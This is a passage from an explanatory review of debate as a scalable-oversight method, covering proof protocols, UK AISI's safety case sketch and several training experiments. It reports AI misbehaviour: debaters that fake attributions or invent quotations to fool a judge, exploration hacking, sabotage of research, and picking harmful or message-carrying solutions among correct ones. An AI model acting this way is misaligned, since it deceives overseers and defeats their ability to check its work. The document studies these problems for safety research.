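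The protocol solves this by making errors spread. It handles many computations at once and arranges their memory states in a table, with one row per computation. Alice first sends checksums of the table, short summaries based on error-correcting codes. If the checksums fit no table close to the true one, many rows would have to change to make them fit, which a random sample can detect. If they do fit a nearby table, they fit only one, so she is committed to it. If her claim is false, this table contains a false piece, and recursively checking the shorter pieces exposes it.

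This doesn't work directly for a computation that consults people, because the protocol still checks the shortest pieces with algebra. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no method of this kind can handle every computation with an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that the obstacle is a computation whose result depends on every one of many random answers.

### When a few wrong answers don't matter

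The AND version of the 729-fact example is such a computation. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that on every question, changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result.

For example, suppose that in the majority version every true claim has six true subclaims out of nine and every false claim has three. As before, Alice needs at least eight false facts to make a false main claim come out true. Changing any seven facts therefore doesn't change the result, and ε is 7/729, or just under 1 percent.

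The simplest protocol applies when the computation's questions to people don't depend on earlier answers:

1. Alice runs the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. She and the judge run an interactive proof of proximity, which tests whether her record leads to "yes". At the end, the judge needs to see only a few entries, at positions that Alice couldn't predict.
3. Alice sends these entries. The judge puts each question to a person and rejects if any answer differs from hers.
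4. A standard interactive proof without an oracle confirms that these are the questions the computation really asks.

Suppose Alice's claim is false. The true record then leads to "no", and because the computation is robust, so does every record close to it. If the judge sees true entries, a proof of proximity very probably rejects. To avoid this likely rejection, Alice would have to send false entries, but people check her answers and the last step checks her questions.

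For a fixed error probability, the judge makes O(1/ε) queries, however many the computation makes. The judge's own computing time includes a term of about ε × ℓ × D, where ℓ is the number of oracle queries in the computation and D is the depth of its circuit. With a million queries, ε = 0.01 and a depth of 100, this term is a million steps, before constants and logarithmic factors. These steps run on the judge's computer and take far fewer resources than human answers.

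### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In the caffeine review, people might first decide which studies have clear flaws and then answer questions only about the others. A false answer at the first level can change which questions come up at the second, and the computation has to be robust to these changes.

This gives Alice a new way to cheat. A proof of proximity can show only that her second-level questions follow from *some* record close to the true first-level record. There may be many such records, and she could choose a convenient one after learning which entries the judge wants to see. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having her send a checksum of every level at the start. At each level, only one record near the true one can match the checksum. The judge then works backwards through the levels, using one proof of proximity for each. With d levels, this takes about d times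 as many queries.

The argument version is simpler and more efficient. Alice puts her whole record into a hash tree, which produces one short fingerprint and lets her later reveal single entries and show that they match it. She then uses Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol to prove that she knows a record that has this fingerprint and leads to "yes". The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them with people.

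If a computation makes a million queries and ε = 0.01, the judge checks 200 answers. A dishonest Alice needs more than 10,000 false answers, so the chance that the judge misses them all is at most 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. With 459 checks, that limit falls to about 1 percent. At ten minutes per answer, 459 checks take about 77 hours, while checking all million would take nearly 167,000 hours.

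### Is human judgement robust enough?

Chen and colleagues defend robustness much as others defended stability, arguing that people make mistakes, so a few wrong answers shouldn't change the result. They also suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

However, their opening example, the AI-drafted contract, doesn't fit the assumption. Every passage has to be correct, so changing a single answer can turn a bad contract into an acceptable one.

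Redundancy doesn't help here. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and the computation asks 31 people about each. To hide one bad passage, Alice has to falsify 16 of the 31 answers about it. The result therefore tolerates 15 changed answers out of 31,000, or about 0.05 percent, and the judge would have to check more than 4,000 answers. Asking one person about each passage would take less work. Asking more people wouldn't change this, because the tolerated fraction is always below 1 in 2,000.

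The assumption is more realistic for claims based on a lot of evidence, such as a pattern that appears in most of several thousand interviews. Even then, it must hold for every question the computation might be given, including those where the evidence is nearly balanced.

An honest Alice can also fail because she sometimes mispredicts human judgement. If she is right 99 percent of the time, all 200 checked answers will match in only 13 percent of cases. At 99.9 percent accuracy, she still fails almost one time in five. The judge accepts no mismatches, even though the computation can tolerate a few wrong answers, so a practical version would have to allow some mismatches and sample more answers to compensate.

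### When the oracle is a polynomial

The other protocol does not require robustness. It assumes that a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers, and that both Alice and the judge can evaluate it at any point. The polynomial is defined over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with its own rules for arithmetic.

Alice constructs a polynomial G, where G(1) is the computation's first question to the oracle, G(2) the second, and so on. She also constructs F, where F(z) is the oracle's answer to G(z). She commits to both and proves, again with Kilian's protocol, that the computation outputs "yes" with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random point u, Alice reveals G(u) and F(u), and the judge queries the oracle once to check that its value at G(u) is F(u).

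If Alice has falsified even one answer, F differs from the correct polynomial. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a field of 2^128 numbers, the two polynomials agree on at most a billion points, so the judge misses the lie with a probability of at most about 3 in 10^30. This protocol is an argument, and its security depends on the difficulty of the SIS problem, which is to find small solutions to certain systems of linear equations.

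The paper's formal definition needs a repair because it uses a polynomial in one variable. If such a polynomial gives only yes-or-no answers to exponentially many different questions, it must always give the same answer. The paper's introduction describes polynomials in many variables, which don't have this limitation, and the proof appears to work for them too.

With one variable per bit, any yes-or-no human judgement of an m-bit question equals a polynomial of degree at most m, so the degree is no obstacle. But the judge has to query the polynomial at G(u), which is almost always a list of arbitrary numbers that doesn't correspond to any question a person could answer. The polynomial's value there is a weighted sum of people's answers to all 2^m possible questions, which nobody could collect.

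A database is a better fit because a computer with a trusted copy can answer the single query without taking any human time. The database's polynomial at a random point is a weighted sum of all the entries, so the query may require reading the whole database, but the computer can do this in one pass. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

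The table shows the resources needed for a fixed error probability. Õ means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors, and the judge's times also leave out the length of each query and of the cryptographic keys.

| Setting | Sound against | Judge's queries | Judge's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions independent of earlier answers | any Alice | O(1/ε) | Õ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Õ(D) |
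| Robust, d levels of questions | any Alice | Õ(d/ε) | Õ(d(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(dD) |
| Robust, with hash functions | polynomial-time Alice | O(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε + n) | O(1) |
| Low-degree polynomial | polynomial-time Alice | 1 | Õ(n) | O(log n) |

### Robustness compared with sensitivity

Robustness is closely related to the stability bound ρ. Li and colleagues point out that if a computation is ε-robust, its fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. This follows from giving each of the ℓ answers a weight of 1/(εℓ). If reversing a set of answers changes the result, the set contains more than εℓ answers, so its weights add up to more than 1, as the linear program requires. The total weight is ℓ × 1/(εℓ) = 1/ε.

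These equal weights are often far from the best ones. In the robust version of the 729-fact example, they give a bound of about 104, while the true value is 27. The difference can be much larger when one answer matters more than the rest. Suppose a claim needs one essential fact and a majority of 999 others, 666 of which are true. Changing the essential fact alone reverses the result, so the computation tolerates no errors. But ρ is only about 5, because Bob can put a weight of 1 on the essential fact and 1/167 on each of the 666. He then draws the essential fact in a fifth of debates, so 21 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 99 percent probability.

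The two methods also fail differently. With the sensitivity check, misjudging how stable most arguments are makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false claims through more easily. The protocols for robust computations never test for robustness, although their soundness (but not their completeness) depends on it. If developers wrongly believe that a computation is robust, Alice may be able to win by changing one decisive answer. Someone therefore has to establish robustness in advance, for false claims as well as true ones.

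Neither framework is a special case of the other. Chen and colleagues' framework requires a circuit that both sides know from the start, and Alice has to run all of it. But the circuit can combine human judgements in any way that is robust overall, and the number of queries depends on ε and the number of levels of questions. Li and colleagues fix only the rule for combining subclaims. Alice chooses the subclaims during the debate and expands a single branch, so the full argument can be too large for anyone to write out. However, the number of debates grows as ρ^d.

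The requirement for a fixed circuit excludes many of the tasks that motivated debate. In the social science project, the AI agent chooses the data and the statistical methods, so nobody can write down the computation beforehand. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle such cases and which realistic tasks are robust.

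## What the theorems leave to training and to the judge

The theorems show that a good strategy exists in a game with fixed rules and an idealised judge. They apply to a developer's trained model only if training has found that strategy, the judge's errors are not systematic, and the model keeps playing the same way after deployment. UK AISI's safety case sketch is the most detailed attempt to list the evidence a developer would need to show that these conditions hold.

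### Where a theorem fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. UK AISI imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. Each run replaces one or two weeks of human work.

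The argument rests on four main claims, and a debate theorem supports parts of two:

| Claim | What a theorem can supply | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | Proof that debaters of feasible size can play it | Evidence that training found it |
| At that equilibrium, the agent rarely gives wrong answers | Proof that debate gives the same answers as a much longer computation | Evidence that the longer computation gives true answers |
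| The error rate stays low in use | Nothing directly | Continued training during use |
| Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster | Nothing | Analysis of what the agent could do in its datacentre |

The "longer computation" in the second claim follows every argument and counterargument to the end and uses human judgement each time, much like checking all 729 facts. Irving divides the problem in the same way in a comment on the sketch, asking first whether this computation is safe even with small errors, and second whether training for debate produces a system that matches it.

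The longer computation can go wrong. As in the iceberg debate, Alice could use one term in two senses, and a person who judges each subclaim alone would not notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but UK AISI acknowledges that prover-estimator debate does not.

The fourth claim depends on how low the error rate is. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and sabotage would require 50 bad ones. With an error rate of 1 percent, we would expect about 10 bad actions. But for ε = 0.05, the prover-estimator theorem guarantees only that more than 75 percent of answers are correct, which would allow almost 250 bad actions. UK AISI assumes that every error does as much harm as possible, because nobody knows where the judge fails.

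To keep the error rate low, developers would continue to run debates on the agent's answers and actions during use and retrain it regularly. This works only if a few bad actions can't do much damage before the next update. Where a single action could be catastrophic, developers would need some other assurance that the model isn't behaving well in training only to act differently later. UK AISI concludes that, with current techniques, even the argument for low-stakes settings is not strong.

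### Convergence and exploration

Training can stop improving the debaters without reaching the equilibrium in the theorem. Each debater may have a strategy that no small change would improve, even though a very different strategy would do much better. Rewards that have levelled off are therefore evidence only of a local equilibrium. UK AISI notes that for games small enough to write out as a table, an algorithm can find a Stackelberg equilibrium in polynomial time, but a debate between language models is far too large for such a table.

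UK AISI worries most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Bob might know a strong objection to Alice's wrong answer and never raise it. The judge would then reward her answer, and the rewards wouldn't show that Bob had a better reply.

One proposed check is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, UK AISI would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. Another check is to take many samples from a model that developers trust and see how much reward the best sample earns. Nobody yet knows how to turn such checks into a guarantee, which UK AISI calls a major gap in its argument.

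### Guan and Hou's experiment

Early experiments with language models mostly tested debate without training the debaters. Michael et al. (2023) and Khan et al. (2024) found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton et al. (2024) found mixed results without that advantage. Many of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. A debater can read the whole passage, so these tasks don't test what happens when finding an error takes more computation than anyone has.

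Guan and Hou also used QuALITY, but they trained both players in prover-estimator debate. Alice opened by claiming that one of the answers was correct. Two commercial language models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the judge at the end.

Both players began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model. In each of up to 100 iterations, Guan and Hou ran three debates per question and updated Bob. They updated Alice only every fifth iteration, to give Bob time to adapt. They trained Alice by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They trained Bob with the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the judge's answer.

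Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear upward trend, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her KL divergence, a measure of how far her outputs had moved from the original model's, barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and Bob gave probabilities near 50 percent even though he could read the passage.

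Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because ordinary training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that rewards honesty. They could be right, since the theorem gives no practical way to find a suitable Bob, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. Bob's training used the judge's answers about the subclaims as labels, so his task was ordinary supervised learning. If he couldn't learn even with labels, the more likely causes are a weak model, noisy labels and incoherent subclaims.

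They also write that the agents learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little Alice changed. They describe two trained baselines, a model that answers directly and an ordinary recursive debate, but report results only for an untrained version of their own system.

The failed debates did not meet two of the theorem's assumptions. Alice did not have stable arguments that she could defend, and Bob did not come close to his best reply. The theorem therefore does not apply to these debates, and their outcome can't count against it. Guan and Hou say that they have not refuted the protocol. They kept the debates shallow and included no test with deliberately hidden flaws.

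The choice of task may have contributed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dilemma for such experiments: ordinary human feedback already works if the task is too simple, and training never gets started if the task is too hard for current models.

### Training debaters on mathematics

Debate training worked better at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not update. The model in training played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

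For comparison, the researchers trained Alice alone to satisfy the same judge, and separately rewarded her directly for matching the answer key. Her best accuracy on new problems was 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with the answer key. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

The results after the peak matter more, because on questions without an answer key, developers would have no way of knowing when to stop training. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. She began to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob, which appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before and Alice's accuracy held up.

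Kenton and colleagues also checked for convergence by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both players improved at first but made no consistent progress after about 40 percent of training, and there was no sign that their strategies were cycling. This supports the claim that training had converged, but not that it had found the best strategies.

In another test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. The reward for convincing the judge overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same accuracy as before. They acknowledge that this test is mild, since a model that follows a bad instruction at first is easier to correct than one that deliberately withholds some strategies during training.

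The success depended on a word limit. Without one, Bob won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited him to between 50 and 150 words, and they think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. A rebuttal from Alice helped, but she too started using capital letters and accusations.

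*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes similar trouble in a separate project, which ran debaters based on Qwen3-30B with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, on easier mathematics problems. Alice's solutions became more accurate than with the judge alone. But in the four-turn version, the judge's decisions became much worse after the first 50 steps, because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn everything in strong language. Sometimes he agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in his final turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

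This is a failure of completeness, because true answers lost when emphatic language swayed the judge. Alice apparently kept improving because a better solution still raised her chance of winning, even when she would probably lose. The result comes from a single training run, and another run could easily give different numbers.

Neither project tested obfuscated arguments, because the debaters discussed one complete solution in a few turns instead of following a single branch of an argument too long to write out. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right. A flaw in Alice's reasoning doesn't show whether it is, so the judge might still have to solve the problem alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

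*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides problems with correct and flawed solutions that experts have checked, so researchers can see whether a debater has found a real error or only persuaded the judge. To test for obfuscation, researchers would also need false arguments whose errors a debater of equal ability can't find, and true arguments that look much the same.

### When people make the same mistake

Random errors by the judge should average out over many debates, but systematic errors don't, because training rewards debaters for exploiting them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that do safety research, arguing that pressure to satisfy reviewers leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

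People can be swayed by rhetoric even when an opponent can object. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's arguments to add logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or extra length, or to fix the judge's attention on an early piece of information. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

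The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This happened whether or not the side was right. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so rhetoric chosen at random would probably have less effect. But training selects for persuasive arguments too. The experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides use the same tricks, as trained debaters probably would.

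Other evidence is more encouraging about human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people as judges for experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, did not improve accuracy.

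With only two answers to choose from, 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. Groups of people improved from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when their votes were weighted. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, which could be due to chance. These mixed results matter because developers will mostly train debaters with AI judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

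In the theorems, the human-judgement oracle is correct by definition, so none of these errors can occur. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) suggests the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. It proposes letting Bob choose a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total and, whenever the debate reaches one of them, replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds under every such set of errors.

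In the 729-fact example, ε = 0.01 would let Bob change seven facts, which is one too few to overturn a true claim under the majority rule but more than enough under the AND rule. Requiring protection against human error therefore excludes many of the arguments that requiring stability excludes.

Which questions we count also matters. If ε refers to a million questions that people ordinarily answer, 1 percent of them is 10,000, and all 729 facts could be among those. Trained debaters might steer towards the strange questions that people get wrong. A reader raised the similar objection that if Alice has to show that a particular program eventually stops, Bob could overrule every answer relevant to it, because those are a tiny fraction of the answers to all questions about programs.

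We could instead count the questions that trained debates actually reach, which developers can observe, but someone would then have to show that people answer them reliably. Asked how to measure ε, one of the researchers suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of expert teams who take more time. Another option was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but this would set ε by usefulness without proving that the setting is safe.

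A computationally limited Bob also can't write down a huge set of questions in advance. UK AISI proposes saving a copy of him at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The judge can test random questions to make sure the copy doesn't overrule people too often. But the copy would need to think through a great deal before the debate begins, and the researchers did not know how to avoid this.

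Irving's example of a bias that would be particularly harmful here is that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to automate safety research. If judges share this optimism, debate could train an AI system to produce safety plans that look better than they are.

### Harmful choices among correct answers

Even a perfect judge of correctness would not stop a misaligned AI system from choosing harmful solutions among the correct ones. A programming task may have thousands of correct solutions, and the system could keep choosing those that make a later attack easier or carry hidden messages. Bob can't win by pointing out an error because every solution is correct. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem.

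They propose a second game to make Alice's choices less predictable:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer. If the test doesn't label it evil, she wins.
3. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an answer of similar quality that passes the test. Otherwise, Alice wins.

Alice doesn't know the test, so Bob can exploit any pattern in her answers. If she has unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose at random among all the high-quality answers. Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful answer has a harmless one of similar quality close to it, so at least half of her answers should be harmless.

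Half is a low standard if one bad answer can do serious damage. The game is more useful when an attack needs many choices to work together. If an attack required 20 particular choices, each with an independent chance of one half, all 20 would favour the attacker only about once in a million attempts. Pfau and Irving don't know whether the game still works this way when the players have limited computing power. They suggest restricting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe, so that training doesn't waste effort on randomising irrelevant details such as variable names.

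One reader thought the idea could backfire because Bob could reverse the labels and call harmless answers evil, which would push an honest Alice towards harmful answers about half the time. One of the researchers replied that harmful answers are rare among good ones, so Bob would mostly choose tests that have nothing to do with safety. The reader preferred to penalise the model for departing from what a person would write. The researcher objected that this would limit the model to human ability and require a continuing supply of human examples.

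The researcher also described an experiment that could show whether the game is useful. Developers would train a model to write code with security flaws, then train it on the game and see whether the flaws become as rare as they were before the first round of training.
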